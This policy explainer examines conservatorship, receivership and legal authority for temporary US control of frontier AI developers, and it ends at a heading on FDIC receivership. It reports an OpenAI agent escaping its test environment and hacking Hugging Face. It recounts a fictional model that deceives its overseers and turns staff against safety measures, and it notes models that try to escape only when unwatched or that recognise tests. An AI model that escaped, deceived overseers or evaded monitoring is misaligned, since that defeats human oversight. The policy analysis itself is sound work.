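# Conservatorship and Receivership as Temporary Alternatives to Nationalizing an AI Developer

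## What temporary state control is, and why it is considered for AI developers

Temporary state control means that a government directs a private company for a period without intending to own it permanently. The United States has used versions of it on failed banks, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the insurer AIG. Since 2024, a growing number of writers, politicians and executives have argued over whether the state should control frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of that argument is about ownership. A government that believes it must control one of these companies in an emergency would face the narrower problem of how to do so for some months or years and still be able to stop.

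A government might take temporary control of an AI developer that runs out of money while hospitals and banks depend on its models. It might also take control of a solvent developer because it fears what the developer is building, who could steal it, or what the developer's managers refuse to do. Most American precedents concern companies in financial trouble, but much of the worry about AI concerns solvent ones.

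### What ownership bundles together

A sole owner of a company holds legal title to it, the power to direct it and the claim on its profits. The law can divide these rights among different parties, but the same party usually holds all three, so people talk about "ownership" as if it were a single thing.

In a nationalization, the state takes ownership of a company with no commitment to give it back. In a conservatorship, shareholders keep their shares, but an appointed official or agency, the conservator, takes over the powers of the company's board, managers and shareholders to preserve the company and restore it to health. In a receivership, the appointed official or agency takes over a company that has already failed, to sell or close it and pay its creditors. In a controlling rescue, the state lends to or invests in a failing company and receives enough shares or rights to direct it,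 as with AIG.

| Form | Legal title | Power to direct | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalization | The state | The state | The state |
| Conservatorship | Existing shareholders | The conservator | Shareholders on paper; the terms of control may suspend or redirect it |
| Receivership | The receiver holds the assets until sale or closure | The receiver | Creditors first, then shareholders if anything remains |
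| Controlling rescue | Shared between the state and earlier owners | The state, through votes or loan terms | Shared, often with the state ahead of earlier owners |
| Ordinary regulation | Existing shareholders | Board and managers, within rules and orders | Existing shareholders, after tax |

German energy law allows for trusteeship, which closely resembles conservatorship. A state body exercises the owners' voting rights, but ownership does not change.

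A government that only wants to stop a model probably doesn't need a conservator. In mid-2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, over a reported way around its safeguards. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes officials, intelligence agencies and cloud companies improvising that decision. By August, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". It did this without owning the developers. A government needs a conservator when someone has to run the company, which means meeting the payroll, deciding what to train next, and keeping a service going that the company can no longer afford.

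### Two senses of "reversible"

Defenders of temporary control often call it reversible. This can mean that the state gives up control, or that the company's owners, staff and business return to roughly where they were before. A government can achieve either without the other.

An exit is the end of state control, whether through return to the owners, sale, closure or conversion to state ownership. It can be fast and complete without restoring anything. If a receiver sells a failed company to a rival over a weekend, state control is over by Monday, but the old shareholders have probably lost everything, and the buyer now decides which staff and products survive. State control can also continue after a company recovers, as the conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did after they returned to profit.

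Even the Fable 5 order, which applied to one company's models and did not affect its ownership, may have lasting effects. Control ended, with Fable 5 returning worldwide on July 1 and roughly 100 vetted US institutions regaining access to Mythos 5. But hospitals and companies had lost the model without warning, and Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) predicts that prudent buyers will split work across vendors and hesitate to build American models into critical operations. Nobody has measured this effect, but a year-long takeover of a whole company would probably have one at least as large.

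### What a frontier AI developer consists of

Whether a company can return to its earlier position after temporary state control depends on its makeup, and an AI developer's makeup is unusual.

Most discussions start with the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so a government can secure the weights by guarding the files but can't recover them once copies have spread. Their commercial value falls quickly. An engineer who spent a few years at a frontier lab and writes as jhallard estimates in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026) that a system handed to the government would fall behind the best closed models within a quarter. The danger may last longer, since a model that can find software flaws can still find them after a better model appears.

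Besides its model weights, an AI developer has other valuable material that an ordinary insolvency adviser might overlook. The law firm Spencer Fane lists internal email threads, customer service logs, annotation datasets and records of human feedback on the company's own models. Other developers want this material for training, and Spencer Fane thinks it may be worth more than anything on the balance sheet.

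A government also cannot seize a lab's researchers. According to jhallard, building a leading model depends on people who make good guesses about training runs under time pressure, and on a lot of luck, rather than on a recipe. The knowledge of a handful of specialists can separate a leading lab from an average one. These people can leave easily because California does not let employers bind them with non-compete agreements, and many are already so rich that another million dollars means little to them. The main evidence jhallard offers is Meta, which hired researchers from rivals on packages worth tens of millions of dollars but had not regained a place among the top US labs when jhallard wrote. One company's experience is weak evidence for a general claim about talent, but it does suggest that money alone won't rebuild a team that has left.

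The same essay contains the best argument against its emphasis on staff departures, which is that every leading lab is trying to automate its research and engineering. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers would fail under pressure, but one with 15 executives overseeing automated research would look much more like a defense contractor, which Washington has decades of experience working with. How much staff departures would harm a conservatorship therefore depends on when the takeover happens.

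The remaining parts are contracts and expectations. Developers have signed computing commitments that jhallard puts at ten and eleven figures, on the assumption that raising more money would be easy. Someone who takes over the developer inherits those commitments but gains no control over the cloud companies. Customers provide revenue, and their use of the products provides data for training the next model. Investors provide the rest of the money as long as they expect growth, and many of them are also suppliers. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, points out that chipmakers and cloud companies are among the biggest shareholders in OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the large AI, cloud and chip companies own parts of each other, so a problem at one could spread quickly to the rest.

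To show how state pressure might affect an AI developer, jhallard invents a scenario in which the government compels Anthropic to strip certain refusals out of a model. Three or four senior people leave, and the reorganizations slow everyone else. Investors start to price in political risk, fundraising falters, and the computing bills come due. The government, afraid of a wider crash, underwrites loans and takes board seats in return. Classified work brings clearances and delays, customers leave, and the state ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier. jhallard says the specifics are made up, so the scenario is an argument about mechanisms and doesn't show how likely they are. It is relevant to designing a takeover because the bailout is a controlling rescue that nobody chose, made necessary by the government's own earlier pressure.

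### The argument over state control, 2024–2026

The people who want more state control disagree about which of the owner's rights the state should hold, and why.

In a June 2026 New York Times op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders argues that developers built their models from humanity's books, code, art and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, and that the public should therefore share both the wealth and the decisions. The bill that followed would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares to block harmful decisions and push for helpful ones. A 5 percent annual dividend would pay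 every American more than $1,000. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) puts the threshold for the tax at $200 million in annual sales and gives the bill little chance in a Republican Congress. Sanders modeled the plan on the lasting funds of Norway and Alaska, and it does not provide for the public to return the shares.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman focuses on who has the power to direct AI companies. He likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not possess. He also objects that people outside the labs cannot tell whether those inside are building something lethal or promoting a bubble before selling their shares. A dividend would not address these concerns.

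A third case starts from commercial failure. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders observe that a frontier model is expensive to train and becomes outdated within months, that the best models are similar, and that open and Chinese competitors give away models that are nearly as good. Investors may conclude that the business will never be profitable, even though huge numbers of people use the products. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the state should then take over the failing companies, run the research side as national laboratories under Congress, and run the computing side like a water or power utility.

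Schneier and Sanders would also cut pay to civil-service levels and let anyone dissatisfied go elsewhere. This conflicts with jhallard's argument. If a lab's capability depends on a few hundred specialists who can easily leave, the public would acquire data centers and aging weights. Schneier and Sanders can answer that they want useful, open models on a modest training budget, not to win a race to the frontier. A slower laboratory might be enough for that purpose, but not for a government that took over a developer because it needed the most capable model.

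It is also not clear that the market is about to reject both OpenAI and Anthropic. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites OpenAI's internal projection of a $14 billion loss for 2026, but also reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $47 billion in May and that the company was on pace for its first profitable quarter.

Some proposals would give the state a share of AI companies' profits but no power to direct the companies. President Trump spoke in June 2026 of a "partnership" with AI companies, which would add them to the roughly 20 firms in which the administration already held stakes. *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026) described OpenAI's offer of a stake as very preliminary. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) sets out what a safe version would need: small stakes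 with capped or suspended votes, held in a fund kept separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, with no special influence over what models produce and no automatic rescue. A conservatorship is nearly the reverse of this arrangement, because a conservator can direct the company but has no claim on its profits unless someone adds terms that grant one.

The opponents object to the government gaining each of the owner's rights. On legal title, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) argue in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that taking half a company's stock, whatever Congress calls the transfer, would probably violate the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. They also doubt that "voluntary" deals are voluntary when the buyer controls the seller's contracts and permits.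 On profits, they expect a regulator to go easy on a company whose share price the government cares about.

Most of the controversy is about the government directing what AI companies do. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that innovation comes from many firms trying things and failing, and that officials who share in running AI would end up choosing which firms and ideas deserve support. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to the board that set airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the airlines had so much influence over the board that the only remedy was to abolish it. A more serious worry is that the government could influence speech. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open in Illinois, and similar influence over an AI company could affect what millions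 of people read. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, warned of "Central Government AI" and said that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way.

Other writers have mostly asked what will happen rather than what should. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Cheng and Katzke do not expect a new Manhattan Project. The AI industry has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, which makes it very different from nuclear research in the 1940s, and some leading labs are deeply embedded in companies worth trillions. They expect the US government to gain control gradually, through measures such as reporting duties, limits on customers, security rules and board seats, and to turn to full nationalization only as a last resort. In their view, ownership and control are separable, and a government worried about national security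 mainly wants control. The legal and financial obstacles may matter less once a government is truly frightened, since jhallard's working assumption is that a sufficiently motivated state will rewrite the rules.

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, told Fast Company for *What AI nationalization could really look like* (2026) that the state is unlikely to buy a leading AI company outright. He thinks the price is too high and the government would probably damage what it was trying to control. But Hammond also told The Atlantic, according to Claw Times, that nationalization could become "potentially imperative" if AI displaced much of the workforce and a handful of companies came to run most of the economy.

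### Where temporary control falls

Hammond's objection to the price of nationalization is the simplest reason to consider conservatorship. The senator's office values half of the large AI companies at $7 trillion, which puts their full value at about $14 trillion. The government pays no purchase price when it appoints a conservator, though owners may sue for compensation afterwards. Conservatorship does less to answer the objection that nationalization would damage the companies, because researchers can quit under a conservator as easily as under a new owner, and customers may not care much who holds the shares.

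The other objections to nationalization apply to temporary control to varying degrees, and a time limit helps only if the control actually ends. The constitutional problem is smaller when shareholders keep their stock, but it increases again if the terms of control make the stock worthless. The state's conflict of interest as both regulator and investor is smaller if it takes no share of the profits. The objection about speech applies in full because it concerns the power to direct the developer, and a conservator has all of that power.

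Hardly anyone in the debate has taken the idea further than this. According to Claw Times's summary, the Atlantic article mentions the conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a precedent but doesn't discuss it further. None of Ramzanali's eight headline proposals for the aftermath of an AI crash is a conservatorship or receivership for developers; the paper opposes bailouts and calls for public benefits, such as equity stakes, in exchange for any relief. The Cairo Review describes escalating measures, from mandatory reporting through conditions on deployment and classified work to outright nationalization, but none in which the state runs a company and then returns it.

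The exception is *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a proposal from the American policy group New Consensus for dealing with insolvent banks and AI companies. A council of agency heads would designate technology firms as systemically important if, for example, hospitals, banks or energy companies depended on them and had no ready substitute. A designated firm that was failing or likely to fail would enter a federal conservatorship like those of Fannie and Freddie. A new agency, FDIC-Tech, would have powers like the "orderly liquidation authority" that Congress gave the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for large financial firms after the 2008 crisis (Zhang, 2026, *Too Scared to Use*). FDIC-Tech could remove the managers and keep the business running as a "bridge entity", similar to the bridge bank that the FDIC runs until it can sell a failed bank's business. It could also freeze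 code, data and model weights, and override contracts that required the company to destroy them. Levies on the industry, including a tax on advanced chips and large training runs, would fund the system.

New Consensus does not intend to return a failed lab to its shareholders. The state would take all of the equity, the shareholders would get nothing, and the lab would become a non-profit research institute modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. In the terms used here, that is nationalization by way of conservatorship. The price formula also suits a permanent takeover. It counts physical assets at their current liquidation value and intellectual property with a record of earning revenue, subtracts debts, and sets goodwill at zero. A powerful model that the company had trained but not yet sold would add nothing to the price.

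Such terms may be defensible for a company whose shares are already worthless, which is the argument New Consensus makes for wiping out the owners of failed banks. They are much harder to defend for a firm that is only "likely to fail", and they don't fit a solvent developer whose models frighten the government. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for taking over a solvent developer of that kind, or for any takeover meant to end with the owners back in charge.

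## Deciding whether to take over, and under what legal authority

No American statute was written for taking over an AI developer. An official who wanted to do so now would have to persuade a judge, probably within days, that a particular danger exists, that nothing short of running the company will deal with it, and that a law passed for another purpose permits the takeover. Most of the emergencies people worry about would not meet the second requirement, because an order, an inspector or a loan would be enough.

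### Naming the problem

A useful description of an emergency includes what someone must do or stop doing, and why the present managers can't or won't do it. "We need control of the lab" does not describe an emergency because it includes neither.

A developer that runs out of money can file for bankruptcy, which stops creditors from collecting while the company keeps operating. The government can also lend to it, or pay it to keep serving the hospitals and banks that depend on it. A takeover adds someone whose job is to keep those services running even when creditors would get more from a quick sale. But a takeover does not itself provide money, so a conservator without a credit line faces the same computing bills as the old managers, and probably fewer willing investors.

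Theft of model weights justifies a takeover mainly when the developer's managers are the security problem, because they refuse to isolate the machines that hold the weights or because one of them is the thief. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, treat theft by a foreign actor as one of three emergencies the US should plan for, and they warn that a leak could badly weaken whatever the government does next. But running the company does not bring stolen copies back, and before a theft the government can usually get what it needs by ordering better security and posting someone on site to check.

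The emergency most people have in mind is a model that its developer cannot control, and a mild example occurred in July 2026. An AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT and an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out complex cyberattacks, and it promised stronger protections around future tests. A conservator would not obviously have helped, because the people who understood the models already worked at OpenAI and wanted to contain them.

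Wasil and colleagues describe a fictional case in which a developer's tests indicate that a new model can nearly deceive the scientists who oversee it. The managers doubt their safeguards but put the model to work on AI research anyway, because they fear that a less careful competitor will get there first. Some employees are alarmed and do not know whom in government to tell. The model wins allies on the staff and helps them argue against colleagues who want more safety measures. An order against one model might not be enough at such a company, since outsiders would struggle to tell whether the work had continued under another name. A takeover would give the government the passwords, the records and the power to decide who may instruct the system. But it would not restrain the competitor, and fear of that competitor is what led the managers to proceed. A government that believed this scenario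 would have to restrain the whole industry, which might be easier with orders than with a conservator at each developer.

The case for a takeover is stronger when a developer defies a lawful order, because the refusal is evidence that orders don't work. Fines may not make the developer comply. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. That comes to $7.3 billion over a year, less than a sixth of the annualized revenue that Anthropic was approaching in May. Managers who think they are months away from the most valuable technology ever built might pay the fines. Judges can also jail people for contempt, and the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let a judge appoint someone else to carry out an act that a party refuses to perform. But officials need to define defiance narrowly. A company that challenges an order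 in court is not defying it, and neither is a company that turns down a request no law obliges it to grant.

Finally, the owners might use a model to attack people or to grab political power. Prosecutors can charge them, but a takeover would remove their control of the system sooner than a trial would. It would also give that control to officials, who could misuse the system in the same ways. In this situation, a controller who answers to a judge is much safer than one who answers to the president.

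Measures short of a takeover can do more damage than officials intend. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it barred access only for foreign nationals. Anthropic cut off everyone because, as Roll Call reported, it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Anyone drafting a narrow order should first ask the company's engineers whether they can limit its effects as intended.

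On-site monitors have the opposite weakness, since they can see a problem but can't stop it. Wasil and colleagues recommend placing resident inspectors inside AI companies, as nuclear regulators do at power plants, and giving them privileged access to security information. An inspector's notes may be the only evidence about a lab that both sides in a later court case would trust, which is a good reason to send inspectors long before anyone considers a takeover.

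### Choosing a trigger

Bank regulators can act when a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, falls below a set share of its assets. The ratio has flaws, but examiners can check it against the books, and it roughly measures how close the bank is to failing. The numbers in AI proposals don't measure how dangerous a developer is. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July, covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That threshold identifies large developers, regardless of how careful they are.

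The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce act against a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute to the harm by helping with a weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or by evading control. The bill doesn't specify how probable the harm must be. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk, and "imminent" means present or impending. Honest officials could disagree about whether the same test results meet this standard, and a dishonest official could easily find an expert to call a risk foreseeable.

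Other drafts have the same gap. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, describes its emergency power as covering models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on the compliance blog Bureau of AI, objects that this standard calls for a judgment rather than a measurement, and that whoever holds the power will have to make it under pressure. Anthropic's draft bill uses nearly the same harm figures as the FRONTIER Act but leaves the decision to a judge in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). A judge is harder for an administration to pressure, but some emergencies may be missed. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines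 its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

Alternatively, events could trigger a takeover instead of forecasts. The FRONTIER Act lists several "critical safety incidents", including unauthorized access to model weights, loss of control of a model, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. An outsider can at least investigate whether these happened. The bill uses them only to require reports, and there are good reasons not to base a takeover on them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 essay from the Canary Institute, interprets "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, and points out that networked test environments always leak.

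A takeover trigger of this kind could be wrong most of the time, even with a good review. Suppose, as a made-up example, that there are 1,000 escapes and the developer truly cannot control the model in 10 of them. The review catches 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags only 5 percent of the others. The government would then take over in 9 real emergencies and about 50 false ones, so roughly five out of six takeovers would be mistakes. A more accurate review would help, but so would using the alarm to start an inspection, which does far less harm than a takeover when the alarm is false.

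Companies can also game an incident trigger. The same essay notes that a developer can reduce reported escape attempts by training a model not to try to escape or by training it to try only when nobody is watching. Outsiders would see fewer reports either way. The deception trigger exempts tests designed to provoke deception, so a company has a motive to describe a lot of activity as testing. Capability tests have similar problems. The developer can put little effort into finding out what its model can do, the model may recognize that it is being tested, and officials can choose the test after deciding which company they want to catch.

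Failure to pay debts when due is much harder to fake, though suppliers who own shares in a developer can hide the problem for a while by extending credit. But officials can't use it to assess a solvent lab, and the government can cause it. A department could suspend a company's main model, wait for its revenue to run out, and then cite the insolvency as grounds for control. A financial trigger therefore needs an exception for distress caused by the government's own orders, or at least a judge who will ask whether those orders caused it.

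The best trigger for a takeover is probably disobedience. An agency gives a specific order, a judge finds it lawful and possible to carry out, and the company does not comply by the deadline. This trigger would cause few false alarms. Officials could still write an impossible order, so the judge has to consider feasibility as well as law. A company could also stall by complying in part. The main drawback is delay. The judge might need only a day or two if the order is already in force, but a model copying itself onto other machines could do a lot in that time. In that case, the shutdown order has to take effect immediately, and the government should take over only if someone disobeys it.

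None of these triggers works if officials learn of the problem too late. Under the July FRONTIER text, an independent auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. The Canary essay counts only about five companies large enough to need such an auditor, and notes that the new regulator would have no subpoena power and no duty to act on the reports it received. Wasil and colleagues suggest a hotline staffed by people who understand AI emergencies, plans with triggers set in advance, and regular drills. Drills are probably the easiest way to find out that a trigger is unusable.

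### What existing law allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which people often mention when they imagine the government seizing an AI lab, no longer includes a power to requisition property. Congress let that power expire in 1953. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes how Title I lets the president require businesses to accept and prioritize federal contracts needed for national defense, and how Title III lets the president offer them financial incentives. Title VII includes a power to collect information, which President Biden used in a 2023 order to make developers report large training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. An order under Title I might give the Pentagon priority access to a model, or give a struggling developer priority access to computing power, but it would not replace the developer's board.

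The remaining powers are not permanent either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), Congress extended the Act in December 2025 to September 30, 2026. A few provisions do not expire, including the president's power to block or unwind foreign investments. In June, Representative Hill of Arkansas proposed extending the Act to 2031 in an *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025, so a lawyer drafting an order should first check that it is in force.

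A less well-known statute, 50 U.S.C. 3816, comes closer to authorizing a takeover. It lets the president order goods from any company able to make them, if Congress has authorized those goods exclusively for the armed forces or for the nuclear weapons program. If the company refuses or fails to deliver on time, the president can take immediate possession of its "plant, mine, or other facility" and run it through a government agency to produce what the government needs. The government must pay the owner fair compensation.

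Section 3816 fits an AI developer badly. The statute refers to articles and materials, and access to a model looks more like a service. A model that the developer sells to everybody is hard to describe as being for the exclusive use of the armed forces, though a special military version might qualify. The developer may not own the facility, since AI companies rent much of their computing from cloud firms. Because the power exists to get things made, a president could make a strained argument for using it to obtain a model for the military, but hardly any argument for using it to stop a dangerous one.

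Emergency economic powers are better suited to blocking transactions than to running a company. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad can block transactions in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Foreign investors hold stakes in several AI developers, so a determined administration might find the foreign interest it needed. But it could confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only from the foreign parties involved. A chatbot's owners would surely also invoke the Act's exemption for informational materials, which two federal judges relied on in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok.

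The government has already used export controls, which rest on a separate law, to restrict an AI company. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes the June restriction on Anthropic as a letter requiring export licenses. President Trump signed an executive order that month ruling out mandatory licensing of models before release, but officials who wanted to act quickly had evidently found another way to stop one. A license requirement does not, however, give anyone the power to hire, fire or spend.

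Bankruptcy can remove a company's managers, but the government does not choose when. In a Chapter 11 reorganization, the existing managers normally stay in charge. A judge can replace them with a trustee for fraud, incompetence or gross mismanagement, or if the change would benefit the creditors and shareholders. The trustee then runs the business for the benefit of its estate, and creditors would object if the trustee kept an unprofitable service for hospitals running for the public's sake. In a railroad reorganization, however, there is always a trustee, chosen from a list that the Secretary of Transportation supplies, and the judge must consider the public interest as well as the creditors' interests. Congress could write a similar chapter for AI developers that hospitals and banks can't do without, but it would not help the government deal with a developer that pays its bills.

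The last existing tool is a court-appointed receiver. The term covers more here than in bank law, because a court's receiver may run a healthy business for years and never sell it. The Securities and Exchange Commission often asks for receivers in fraud cases, and judges also appoint them when a defendant repeatedly disobeys court orders. In 2005 a federal judge decided to put medical care in California's prisons under a receiver after the state failed to carry out reforms it had agreed to, and the receivership was still in place nearly twenty years later.

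A receiver is a remedy, so someone must first have a legal claim, and fear of a model is not enough. Congress could create a claim by making it illegal to keep running a model after a valid suspension order. The government could then sue a developer that ignored the order and ask the court for a receiver to enforce it. This is the most plausible way to take control of a solvent company, and it requires only a modest addition to current law.

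### Could the president act without a statute?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. Hours before it was due to start, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States. Truman reported the seizure the next day to Congress, which took no action. The companies sued and won an injunction at the end of the month. On June 2, the Supreme Court ruled for them 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

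Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that it came from neither. Being commander in chief did not entitle Truman to take private property to keep a labor dispute from halting production. Two statutes did allow seizures, the provision that is now section 3816 and the requisition title of the Defense Production Act, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. Its lawyers complained that the second was too cumbersome for a crisis. Congress had also considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes when it wrote the labor law of 1947, and had decided against it.

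Courts today mostly use Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorted presidential actions into three categories. A president who acts with the authorization of Congress has the most power. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", as Jackson called it, where the result may depend more on events than on abstract theory. A president who acts against the will of Congress has the least power and can rely only on powers the Constitution gives the president alone. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had already provided other ways to deal with the problem.

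If a president today ordered the Commerce Secretary to seize a solvent AI developer because its newest model was dangerous, government lawyers would argue that the order fell in the zone of twilight because Congress has passed no law on dangerous models. They would also argue that a model that might kill thousands of people is a more serious emergency than a wage dispute. The three dissenters in *Youngstown* thought the emergency of 1952 was enough to justify a seizure, and a modern court might find this one more compelling.

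The company's lawyers would reply that Congress has considered the power to seize businesses many times and has always limited it. Congress let the requisition title lapse, restricted section 3816 to cases where a company refuses a military order, and reserved confiscation under the emergency economic powers for armed hostilities. The lawyers' argument seems stronger, although nobody can be sure until a court hears such a case. A creative reading of an old statute probably wouldn't give the government the authority either. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that agencies need new legislation even to require approval before a model's release, a smaller step than running the whole company, because the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine demands clear permission from Congress for actions of great economic or political importance.

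The owners would also make constitutional claims. They could demand compensation, object that they had no hearing, and argue that government control of a model interferes with speech. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that the law on software is unsettled. They also think courts would presume against any scheme that stops researchers from publishing, unless the government could prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

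If the government lost in court, some effects of the takeover would remain. Truman held the steel mills for about eight weeks and returned them easily, partly because the same executives had run them throughout. In eight weeks, the government could copy an AI developer's weights onto its own machines and the developer could lose its best researchers, and an injunction could not reverse either.

### What the 2026 bills would change

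By early December 2026, Congress had several proposals before it, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. The table also includes the Lieu–Moran bill and Anthropic's draft.

| Proposal | Grounds for acting | Who decides | What the government could do |
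|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use |
| MONITOR Act | The model lacks approval | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Refuse permission to release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Serious and immediate danger, or failure to meet federal safety standards | Secretary of Commerce | Halt a model, place evaluators inside the company, limit how fast capabilities grow |
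| Lieu–Moran bill | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | Department of Homeland Security | Shut down or limit a model |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent threat of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | A judge in Washington | Prohibit a model's release or use |

Every power in the last column applies to models or to how a company develops them. Nothing in these proposals, as their sponsors and Hashim and colleagues describe them, would let an official replace a company's board. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would give the government a large say in what a lab does by letting it cap the growth of the lab's capabilities and require human oversight of its research. Managers would still pay the staff and sign the contracts. The Act's emergency halting power would start almost immediately, but most of the rest would take 18 months to start.

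Under the July FRONTIER text, the Secretary could issue a provisional emergency order that binds the developer on receipt, without advance notice if the danger left no time for it. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The government would bear the burden of proof. The provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. Until the final order, no court could suspend the restrictions except on constitutional grounds. For comparison, the steel companies whose mills Truman seized got an injunction in about three weeks. Fines could reach $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and willful violations would be crimes.

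This bill would make it harder to take over a developer to halt a dangerous model. One subsection makes these orders the only way for any federal officer, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other law, including a later conservatorship law, could authorize such a restriction only if it expressly referred to the section. A presidential seizure for this purpose would therefore almost certainly fall into Jackson's weakest category of presidential power. The rule would not apply to a takeover for insolvency or one that kept every model running.

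The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The sponsors may have had military work in mind, but the exclusion might also cover a lab under a federal conservator. If so, the Secretary could not use these orders against a lab that the government was running. A conservatorship law should ensure that the orders can apply to such a lab.

A bigger omission in all the proposals is that they deal carefully with how to shut down a model but don't provide for the company that owns it. Suspending its main product for 90 days could bankrupt the company, particularly if the Secretary kept renewing the order. Customers who depended on its other models would then lose those as well, and the people guarding its weights would stop getting paid.

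### A decision sequence

1. Write down the harm, and the specific act that would prevent it. If the act is to stop a model, inspect a lab or pay a bill, use an order, an inspector or a loan. Go on only if someone has to run the company.

2. Find out who can physically carry out that act. It may be a cloud company or a single security team, in which case an order to them will work faster than a new chief executive.

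3. Give the managers a specific order with a deadline they can meet, unless the managers are themselves the danger. Record what they do. Their response is the best evidence a judge will get.

4. Ask a judge, or at least someone outside the agency that wants control, to confirm that the danger is real and the order has failed. If the company's finances are the reason, this person should also check whether the government caused the distress.

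5. Match the problem to a law. A company that can't pay its debts belongs in bankruptcy, with public money if its services are vital. A company that disobeys a court may get a receiver. Section 3816 is worth a look only if the government ordered something for the military and the company refused to supply it.

6. If no law fits, keep the model shut down under whatever order is available and ask Congress for a conservatorship statute. Congress can move in days when it is frightened, and a seizure without its support will probably lose in court after the damage is done.

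7. Before anyone takes possession, bar both sides from copying the weights elsewhere or deleting records until the court has ruled. Leave the existing staff in their jobs wherever they aren't the problem, as Sawyer did with the steel executives, so that a judge who rules against the government still has a company to give back.

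## Closing or selling a failed company through FDIC receivership

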